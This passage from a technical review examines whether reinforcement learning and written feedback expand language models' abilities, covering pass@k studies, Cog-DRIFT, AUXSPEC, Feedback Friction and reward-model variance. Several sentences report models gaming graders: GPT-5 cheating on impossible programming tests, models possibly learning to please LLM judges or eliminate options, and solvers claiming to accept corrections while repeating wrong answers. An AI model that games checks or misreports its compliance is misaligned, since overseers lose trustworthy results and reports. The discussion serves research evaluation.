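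Pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. Within 128 attempts, the resulting model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with up to ten operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they used. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems of that length and on the longer ones. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or much too hard.

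Luck can hardly explain these gains, because a solution counted only if the answer and every step were correct. The gains also came from reward, in the sense that nobody showed the model a solution with more than ten operations. But the model had already learned each operation in pre-training, and it now learned to chain more of them together.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two camps studied different problems. Studies that found no gain at large k mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while those that found gains often used artificial tasks that pre-training hardly covered. This explanation is plausible, but experiments with 100-million-parameter models and puzzles made of identical small steps cannot show how wide the productive range is for a large model working on real problems.

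The next experiment shows how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model already knows. Pre-training included problems of every length in one type of story but only two-operation problems in another. When the second type made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to that type. At 1%, the same reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

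More examples helped further. Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token training, on solutions near the limit of the model's ability. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Ten steps at even odds

Both camps can be right about the same model. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model now often solves a problem it almost never solved before.

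The table shows what a researcher would see with different numbers of attempts.

| Steps | Success per step | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 12% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.5 | one in a trillion | one in nine billion | one in a billion |
| 40 | 0.9 | 1.5% | 85% | over 99.9% |

Whether the base model seems able to solve the ten-step problem depends on how many times it is sampled. A researcher who draws 128 samples will usually conclude that it can't, while one who draws 1,024 will more often conclude that it can. For the forty-step problem, no realistic number of samples would produce a solution from the base model, so the same improvement in the individual steps looks like a new ability.

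Wang, Li and colleagues tested this account with four invented systems of calculation. One describes moves along a number line in a cipher, and another adds letters on the rotors of a simplified Enigma machine. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each required a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% were solved at least 12.5% of the time after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

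Nobody had shown these models a solution with more than one operation, so here too they learned from the reward, although the researchers helped by choosing the right parts to practise. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models gained a new capability. They count a model as incapable if it fails all 128 attempts, which is a weak test by their own arithmetic. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and so solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts it would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

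The average reward on the single operations started near zero, so the models may first have had to learn the unfamiliar notation or the required answer format. Learning this would also help them on longer problems and could explain some of the gains, but it is a different process from making a half-reliable step more reliable.

If a model gets nine of ten steps right every time but the tenth only once in a million attempts, multiplying the success rates means it solves the whole problem only once in a million attempts, and further practice on the nine won't change that. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, which can mislead because one early misreading may spoil every later step. Training on the parts also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost little accuracy.

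### Help that fades during training

If a policy never succeeds on a problem, developers can help it achieve its first successes and then withdraw the help. Agashe and colleagues did this by placing two solved examples in front of some training prompts. The share of prompts with examples fell steadily from half at the start of training to zero by the end. For the programming language Q, the examples came from a bank of 50 correct programs. For the puzzles, another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote out the reasoning for 20 solved problems per task.

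The table uses their results to compare the examples and the reward, separately and together. It gives success rates on new problems for a 7-billion-parameter model writing Q and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the other tasks. In the last two columns, the models had no examples in the prompt.

| Task | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | GRPO alone | GRPO with fading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
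| Programs in Q | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26.3% |
| Sorting words | 1.3% | 8.7% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Manipulating matrices | 1.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

For Q, neither the examples nor the reward achieved much alone, but together they taught the model to solve about a quarter of the problems. The examples probably led the model to write occasional correct programs, which the reward then made common. A model fine-tuned on the 50 programs before GRPO, instead of being shown them as examples, might have done just as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the gradual withdrawal of the examples matters.

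The benefit of fading examples also depended on the algorithm. With RLOO in place of GRPO, they raised word sorting from 20% to 67% but lowered matrix manipulation from 8.7% to 1.7%. All these figures are for single attempts, so they can't show whether the untrained model would have caught up given many attempts.

In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) put part of the answer into the question. They rewrote mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 64 attempts, adding four options, ten options, or a partly hidden answer such as "1__" for 101. The model still had to write out the value, not just the letter of an option. Given four options, it was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

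In a pilot, a model was fine-tuned on correct solutions to the rewritten problems and then tested on the original versions. It solved 11.1% of the originals when the rewritten problems had four options, 15.5% when they had ten, and 18.9% when their answers were partly hidden. Because it had trained on versions of the same problems, it may have remembered some of the answers. In the main comparison, Qwen3-4B scored only 4.3% on the hard problems after the same kind of fine-tuning.

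The full method uses GRPO and moves each problem to a harder format once the model gets it right at least half the time. On the hard problems, it brought Qwen3-4B from 0% to 10.1% and Llama 3.2 3B from 0% to 8.6%. Plain GRPO on the original problems brought Qwen to 6.4% but left Llama at 0%. A model that has failed 64 times could still have a success rate as high as 4.6%, and the researchers suggest that rare successes may have started the learning. They also mention that Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards carry no information.

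The options and the visible digits come from the answer key, which plain GRPO also uses to compute rewards, so Cog-DRIFT adds no worked solutions. It moves information from the grader to the prompt to make success more likely, and the model still learns from the reward. A model could exploit this by eliminating options instead of solving the problem, so results on other tests matter more than those on the hard set. Qwen rose from 15.7% to 18.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard, another set of difficult problems, and from 46.9% to 51.7% on AIME 2024, but slipped from 41.7% to 40.3% on AIME 2025.

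The pass@128 gains reported by Chen, Prasad and colleagues are too small to support their interpretation that the model acquired new reasoning. The gain over the untrained model was 3.33 percentage points on each AIME test, which is one problem out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it was 2.02 points, or four questions out of 198. These questions have four options each, so a model with 128 attempts has many chances to guess the right one.

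Their data also show that a model can fail to solve a problem because the problem itself is flawed. The first collection contained 8,922 problems, some of which were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had wrong answers in the key. The researchers kept only the problems where the majority answer from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, agreed with the key, which left 958. Some of the discarded problems were probably sound but too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, a count of problems that a model "cannot solve" is of little use until someone has checked that they have solutions.

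Cai and colleagues added more information than either of these methods did. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen for its current ability. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain GRPO left it almost unchanged.

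None of their runs separates the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of problems, so the result doesn't show which of them moved the boundary. A few dozen solutions are very little text, but each contains a method that the model had rarely or never found in 256 attempts. The solutions also demonstrated a style that the model could apply to any problem, which included checking the work halfway through and considering an alternative approach.

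Some of the baselines look strange as well. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt before training, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. This suggests that a length limit or the answer format lowered some models' scores, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish and format answers correctly. The counts of unsolved problems also do not always match the pass@256 scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86.

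### Thirty-three problems to one

The clearest recent case of a trained model keeping its lead at large k involves a task that rarely appears in ordinary text. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) taught models to write formal specifications, which use a language called Lean to state exactly what a program must do. Given a programming problem in English, the model has to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for them.

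The first stage of training fine-tuned the models on 19,492 samples from larger models and from successful attempts by a model in training. The second stage used reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks that did not overlap with the first set. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, wrote an acceptable specification for 300 test problems.

| Stage | Within 1 attempt | Within 4 attempts |
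|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 18.7% | 40.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 84.3% |

If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent, the fine-tuned model should have caught up with the final model given enough attempts. It solved 85.7% of the problems within 256 attempts, still less than the 88.2% that the final model solved within eight. Within 256 attempts, the final model alone solved 33 of the 300 problems, and the fine-tuned model alone solved one. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

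Lucky guesses are less of a problem here than with a numerical answer, because a specification has to compile, give the right verdict on test cases and satisfy several language models acting as judges. Experts who reviewed 100 accepted specifications found 90 correct. A faulty specification has many chances to be accepted in 256 attempts, but that applies to both models. The final model may have had an advantage because it was rewarded on the same criteria as the test and could have learned to satisfy the judges. However, its first-attempt score also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that compares each specification with an expert's, so that advantage can't be the main explanation for its improvement.

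It is harder to say that reward alone taught the model to solve the 33 problems. The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from thousands of demonstrations what a specification looks like. The reward gave partial credit for each stage that a specification passed, so the model could usually learn something even from a group of failures. Failed attempts for the model to repair made up 40% of each training batch, with compiler messages or the judges' comments in the prompt. Wang, Yuan and colleagues show that a complete programme of reinforcement learning can take a model well past where demonstrations left it, but a reward that only marked answers right or wrong might not have done so.

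The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' account. Fine-tuning enabled the model to succeed sometimes on a task that pre-training had barely covered, and reinforcement learning was most productive when it started from that level of ability.

### From skill to conduct

Much feedback concerns a model's conduct rather than its skill, such as whether it admits what it does not know or answers calmly and politely. Few of these qualities can be checked against an answer key. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) made an older counterpart to the elicitation argument, claiming that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training and that alignment training only teaches it which formats to use with people. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, feedback on tone only has to select a manner the model already has, but feedback cannot teach a missing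 skill this way.

The claim is hard to test as stated because "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), critics, including Lambert in 2025, took it to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance. They then showed that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

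*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the disputed words with a measure: the length of the program needed to reach a given performance with the model's help. A behaviour is superficial to the extent that a short program, such as a brief prompt, can bring it out. Tests on untrained, pre-trained and post-trained versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, showed that after post-training, much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance. This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which pre-training can put a performance within a model's range but leave it reachable only through a long program, and post-training shortens the program needed.

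For conduct, however, pass@k is the wrong measure, because users care about how reliably a model behaves. A model that gives one honest answer in 256 attempts is not honest. A better measure is the chance that all k responses are acceptable, which is p^k if each response is independently acceptable with probability p.

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a response is acceptable, from 0.9 to 0.999. At ten attempts, pass@k is practically 100% before and after training, so it shows no improvement. But the chance that 100 responses in a row are all acceptable rises from 0.003% to 90%. Yue and colleagues treat making existing behaviour more frequent as a limitation when the subject is mathematics, but it is most of what a developer wants from training on conduct.

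Tone fits this description well. Pre-training text contains plenty of polite, blunt, formal and casual writing, so a base model will produce almost any common register some of the time, and training can reinforce it with rewards. Honesty fits only partly. A model can easily write "I am not sure", but to write it in the right places, it must distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't. Kang and colleagues' control model, for example, learned to write "I don't know" but not when to write it.

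Experiments with faulty programming tests suggest that honest behavior is sometimes very easy to bring out. On one set of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, strict instructions almost ended GPT-5's cheating, so the model could already behave honestly on them. Instructions helped less on longer software repairs and in *BAITBENCH*.

These results don't show why the instructions fell short. If a model can tell a shortcut from a valid method but seldom acts on the difference, rewards can reinforce the times when it does. If it can't tell them apart, it lacks a skill that honest behavior requires, and rewards for honesty will have the same limits as rewards for mathematics.

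## Do written corrections work where rewards fail?

When every response in a group earns zero reward, a written correction can still identify the error, so it might teach the model something the reward cannot. The model may internalise the correction and get later problems right without it. Or it may only revise its answer while the correction is in the prompt, and make the same error again once the correction is gone.

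*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides research on verbal feedback along similar lines, and notes that training methods differ in how much of the text they keep. Some condition the model on the full critique, while preference training reduces the critic's opinion to a single label.

### Ten attempts with a well-informed tutor

*Feedback Friction* tests revision under near-ideal conditions. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the question, the earlier attempts, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. It then writes advice on where the solver went wrong. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears anyway. The solver receives the whole history and tries again, up to ten times.

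The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all strong models in early 2025. Seven of the nine tasks came from existing tests: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA) and multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA). The other two tasks were two types of five-digit multiplication.

Detailed advice helped a good deal. Llama 4 Maverick finished with 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress usually slowed after two to four rounds, and every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound advice. The best solvers ended 15 to 25 points short of that accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

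On MMLU, a solver could have done better without understanding the advice. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected letter would be right by its fourth attempt. But the solvers often went back to the same one or two letters.

The scores count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so repeated attempts alone would have produced some of the improvement. One breakdown suggests that the advice also raised the model's success rate within the conversation. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Llama 3.3 for each of 450 ordinary multiplication problems, and on 360 of the problems it was right at most about 10% of the time. With feedback, it solved 73.1% of those 360. Ten independent attempts would solve 65% at a 10% success rate, and about 40% at 5%, the model's success rate on its first attempt at these problems.

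### Base ten and base sixteen

For ordinary multiplication, the worked solutions split each factor in two (19,365 becomes 19,000 + 365) and add up the four partial products. The filter hid the partial products as well as the total, so the solver still had to calculate them. Both Claude models ended with scores close to 100%. The worked example in the paper gives a total of 242,579,910, but its four partial products add up to 242,720,910. The Claude models could hardly have scored so well if the answer key contained many such errors.

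In the second version, the solver had to treat similar digits as base-16 numbers, so that 69837 × 17635 is 9A3BDDD63. No solver got more than 20% of these problems right in ten attempts, even though the feedback revealed more, showing the partial products and hiding only the final sum.

A correction like this supplies the procedure, but the solver still has to carry it out in a number system it has probably practised very little. A model that gets each column of a nine-digit sum right 80% of the time gets the whole sum right only 13% of the time, and telling it how to add does not make each column more reliable. The tutor may be part of the problem, since the researchers acknowledge that imperfect understanding of base-16 arithmetic also made the feedback worse. They lowered the target to allow for this, but the solvers still missed it. The result leaves open whether these networks could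 represent base-16 multiplication, because nobody trained them on it.

### What counts as resistance

To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two Claude solvers never solved on four of the tasks. The table shows the share it attributed to "feedback resistance", meaning the solver failed to use good advice.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
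|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

It attributed most of the rest to faulty advice. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The percentages for AIME and GPQA are probably based on very few errors, since AIME has only 30 problems and six errors out of seven would give 85.7%. The classification also leaves out the base-16 problems, where an explanation would have been most useful.

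The "resistance" label may apply even when a solver follows the advice but gets the calculation wrong. The labelling instructions offered six categories, including one for problems beyond the model's knowledge. The published table has only three, and their description does not explain what happened to the cases beyond the model's knowledge. The table therefore shows that bad advice was not the main obstacle, but not whether solvers ignored good advice or were unable to apply it.

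Some resistance to feedback may be reasonable. In the example the researchers print, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work, and repeated that answer after vague advice to look for an earlier crop. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong.

In more than 95% of their replies about the advice, the solvers wrote that they understood it, and in more than 96% they wrote that they were willing to update. After one such reply about a geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout gave the same wrong answer, 1/4, for the same reason as before. A model's statement that it has accepted a correction is therefore poor evidence that its next answer will change.

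### Does confidence explain it?

*Feedback Friction* changed its account of the cause between versions. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers list overconfidence among the explanations they ruled out. The abstract published at NeurIPS 2025 reports the opposite, that answers given with high confidence remain resistant to correction.

The difference comes from how they measured confidence. Their first measure was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This predicted whether the first answer was right, but it had no consistent relation to how much feedback helped. The second measure, semantic entropy, depends on whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The researchers drew 50 answers, grouped them by final answer and calculated

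H = −Σ P(group) · log P(group)

If all the answers agree, H is 0. If the probability is split evenly between two answers, H is 0.69, and between five it is 1.61. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors when H was low, and between 40% and 80% of them when H was high.

The published version is the one to rely on, but the correlation explains less than it seems to. According to the paper's definition, the prompt for the 50 samples included the earlier answer and the feedback. A model that repeats one wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback has already failed to use it, so the measure partly describes the failure it is supposed to predict. A model whose answers vary will also make more distinct guesses in ten attempts, and so solve more problems even if the feedback is useless. The researchers say they have no definitive account of the mechanism.

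Raising the sampling temperature after each failure made little difference by itself. Drawing 25 answers at each round and discarding those that had already proved wrong improved results substantially, but the solvers still fell short of their targets, so repetition was only part of the problem.

Familiarity with the subject, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, showed no consistent relation to the effect of feedback. The three Llama models tended to fail on different questions. Of the 141 ordinary multiplication problems that at least one model failed, only one was failed by all three, although on AIME it was 5 out of 14. Most of the multiplication problems that one model failed could therefore be solved by a similar model. But the overlap will be small if even one of the models rarely fails, so this is weak evidence about why the others failed.

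### Do smaller models gain more from feedback?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the small model gained more from corrections, whereas one would expect larger models to make better use of them if a lack of capacity were the main obstacle. The researchers took responses by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant four kinds of errors in them. One error names the wrong software library, and another omits the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive accounts. Simulated users then stated the fix, pointed out the problem, or said only that the response was wrong.

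Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the responses with and without this feedback. They also revised 1,000 responses that real users had complained about. The table shows how many issues they resolved. The last column gives the gain from feedback as a share of the cases the model failed to resolve without it.

| Issues | Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Share of failures removed |
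|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 36% |

Qwen gained more percentage points than Gemini in both settings, so the researchers conclude that smaller models benefit far more. But Qwen also had many more failures to fix. Feedback fixed about the same share of each model's failures on the planted errors, and a much larger share of Gemini's on the real complaints. The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because the model that judged whether an issue was resolved agreed with a human annotator only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

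Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for the failures in base-16 multiplication, but a poor one for Qwen3-8B's. For roughly a third of the planted errors, Qwen3-8B could write the right text, but only after feedback supplied what was missing. Changing the name of a library takes little skill once somebody has pointed out the mistake. In base-16 multiplication, the solver had detailed advice and still could not produce the right answer. The two studies' tasks differ too much to show whether newer models are better at using difficult corrections.

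*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also suggests why earlier work found little value in users' feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared pairs of revisions where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue. For planted errors, it preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of Qwen's pairs but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. For real complaints, it did so in 54% and 34%, respectively. An evaluation based on such preferences would miss much of the benefit of feedback.

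Errors that a model cannot repair by itself are also harder for it to recognise. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one was correct. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time for requests where it could repair the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for requests where it had needed feedback.

### Giving the corrected answer first

A model's ability to revise its answer when corrected is of limited use to someone who asks a question once and has no correction to offer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model with written feedback but test it without any. They train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times as large, as the critic.

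For each problem x₀, the learner writes an answer y₀, which receives a reward. The critic then critiques the answer. The problem, answer and critique form a new prompt x₁, and the learner responds with a revised answer y₁. This answer receives its own reward. The simplest way to train on this exchange is to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

Song and colleagues found that this improved the second answer, but that the first was usually no better than after GRPO without critiques. Making a good revision more probable after x₁ does not necessarily make it more probable after x₀. The learner could even raise the total reward without using the critique.

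Their first method, self-distillation, connects the revised answer to the original prompt. The learner writes y₁ with the critique in view, and training then adjusts the probability of that same text given the problem alone:

update to the weights ∝ A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

A is the advantage of the revision. The same model is both teacher and student, except that the teacher has read the critique.

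### Which average to subtract

The advantage is the reward for the revision minus a baseline. By analogy with GRPO, the baseline would be the average reward of the revisions in the group. Suppose a learner gets a problem wrong in all eight first attempts, and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. Every revision then earns the average reward, so every advantage is zero and the learner gains nothing from the corrections. If each revision independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight will be correct in about 66% of groups.

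Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. In the same example, every revision has an advantage of 1. If only two of the eight are right, those two have an advantage of 1 and the others 0. The signal weakens as the first attempts improve and the learner no longer needs it.

They also leave out a correction that is justified in statistical theory. The learner wrote y₁ after reading the critique, so y₁ does not represent what it would write after x₀. Multiplying each update by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁) would remove this bias, but the ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it varies enormously between long answers. If each of 200 tokens is 3% less probable without the critique, the ratio is about 0.002. In the experiments, including the ratio made training unstable even when the researchers limited its size.

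Leaving it out also affects rare behaviour, as the policy with a single score θ shows. Let p be its chance of success without the critique and q its chance with it. With the ratio included, the expected gradient is p(1 − p), exactly as with ordinary rewards. With the ratio left out and p as the baseline, it is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

At p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, the first expression is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.5, which is 500 times larger. Without the ratio, a successful revision works much like a demonstration that the learner generated for itself.

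### Learning to write the critique

Song and colleagues' second method, feedback modelling, adds an ordinary next-token loss to the reward training, so that the learner also learns to predict the critique from the problem and its own answer. Even if both attempts fail, the learner can still learn from every token of the critique.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques can improve a model's first answer because predicting critiques and solving problems draw on the same internal representations. With rewards alone, if only a fraction ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. The successes may also reveal only a few of the useful directions in which the representations could change, and critiques can supply others. The proof assumes a fixed set of attempts and a much simplified model, so it makes the explanation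 plausible but does not show that it accounts for the results.

The table gives the accuracy of first answers, with no critique in the prompt. Both new methods add their own loss to reward training. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems used for training.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
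| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Critiques made the biggest difference on the first three tests, which are puzzles generated by a program. On Binary Matrix, the untrained model was right once in a thousand attempts, so rewards alone had very little to reinforce. Two-attempt GRPO still reached 95% on first answers to that puzzle without either new method, so learning to revise evidently did carry over to the first answer there, contrary to the general finding.

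The gains in mathematics were smaller, and the largest on AIME was about one problem in 30. Self-distillation also raised story-writing scores on LitBench from 6.83 out of 10 after single-attempt GRPO to 8.80. But a language model assigned those scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly.

The content of the critique mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct revisions alone also did worse than the full method. *Feedback Descent*, a 2025 method that uses feedback to improve text without changing the weights, scored 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model.

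In the case studies, critiques helped the learner break habits that reward training can get stuck in, such as declaring every problem infeasible. But the critic was thirty times as large as the learner, so it may also have passed on a good deal of its own skill. None of the baselines trained the learner on solutions written by the critic, so the results don't show whether critiques teach more than demonstrations from the critic would.

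After feedback modelling, the learner can also critique its own answers when no critic is available. This improved its answers on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Tayal and colleagues point out that self-critique can't identify information the model lacks.

### Training the critic as well

An accurate critique can still be useless to the model that receives it. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) therefore train the critic as well as the solver, and reward the critic when the solver's revised answer is correct. They call the method bilevel because the critic has to improve its feedback while the solver learns to use it.

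They first measured how often plain GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 200 programming problems and groups of four responses, 83% of responses earned no reward and 74% of groups had identical rewards. If every response had the same 83% chance of failure, only about 47% of groups would have identical rewards, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain problems. In this run the reward stayed at zero for about 600 steps.

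On MATH-500, an untrained solver scored 26.2%, and GRPO raised this to 36.6%. Adding critiques from a fixed critic raised the score to 39.6%, while training the critic and solver together raised it to 46.6%. Critiques therefore helped considerably more when the critic adapted to the solver than when it stayed fixed.

This gain is in revising, though. The method rewards only the revised answer, which the solver writes after seeing the critique, while plain GRPO has neither a critique nor a second attempt. The same reward also reinforces the first answer, so a wrong first answer that leads to a correct revision becomes more probable. The objective also does not distinguish a critique that explains an error from one that gives the solution. Singh and colleagues' method could therefore produce two models that work well together without teaching the solver to answer correctly on its own, which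 is the purpose of Song and colleagues' training.

### When the revision fails too

Self-distillation can pass on an improvement only after the critique has produced one. If the first attempts and the revisions all earn zero, the revisions' advantages are also zero, and this part of the training stalls just as GRPO does. With detailed advice, the solvers still failed more than 80% of the base-16 problems in ten attempts, so those problems would have provided no correct revision to distil. If the reward gives partial credit, the revision need not be perfect. A story that improves from 4 to 6 out of 10 gives the learner something to imitate, but replacing one wrong multiplication answer with another does not.

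Feedback modelling can continue even when no revision succeeds, because there is still a critique to predict. Testing whether learning to describe a mistake is enough to stop making it would require problems of this kind. Unlike self-distillation, feedback modelling has no reward to filter out bad critiques, so it trains on those too. In one case from *Feedback Friction*, GPT-4.1 mini, the tutor, had the correct answer to a question about an insurance contract but still advised the solver that the insurer's duty to pay probably depended on the customer's premiums. According to o4-mini's reading of the answer key, the duty did not depend on them. A learner trained to predict this critique would learn the tutor's mistake.

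## What does this mean for building and judging reward models?

Developers tend to choose reward models by accuracy, which is how often a model puts two responses in the right order, because wrong scores can mislead the policy being trained. In their work on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy is not enough, because training also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy actually gives.

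### Two reward models with the same ranking

Razin and colleagues compare a reward model r with a ground truth reward r_G, the unknown score that would capture exactly what people want. For one prompt, accuracy is the share of response pairs for which r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′). Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses:

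reward variance = average of [ r(x, y) − mean reward ]² = ½ · average of [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]²

Here y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. Accuracy ignores the size of the reward differences, and developers often measure it on responses that other models wrote. Reward variance depends on both the size of the differences and the policy. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only if their scores are on a common scale.

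The table shows two reward models that score the same four responses, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Response | How often the policy gives it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Third | 49.9% | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Worst | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |

Both models order all six pairs correctly. But the reward variance is 0.25 for model A and 0.0021 for model B, about 120 times lower, because model B clearly separates only the two responses that the policy almost never gives. If the true reward equals model A's scores and each response has its own trainable logit, then at the start of training the true reward rises 50 times as fast with model A as with model B.

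GRPO would hide much of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Most groups would contain only the two common responses, so the division would scale model B's gap of 0.02 up to about the same size as model A's gap of 1. It would also amplify any random error in the scores, so a gap of 0.02 is useful only if the reward model's scores are more precise than that. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carried over to training with GRPO.

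### The inverse cube root

Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time T for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount satisfies

T ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

C depends on the size of the gain, the penalty coefficient β, the maximum response length and how sensitive the token scores are to the weights. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

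The cube root comes from the group's 2023 bound on the gradient, which uses the two-thirds power of the standard deviation, and this equals the cube root of the variance. A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. The new part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the weights move slowly and the gradient cannot grow fast. The result is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. For models A and B, the minimum times differ by a factor of about 5.

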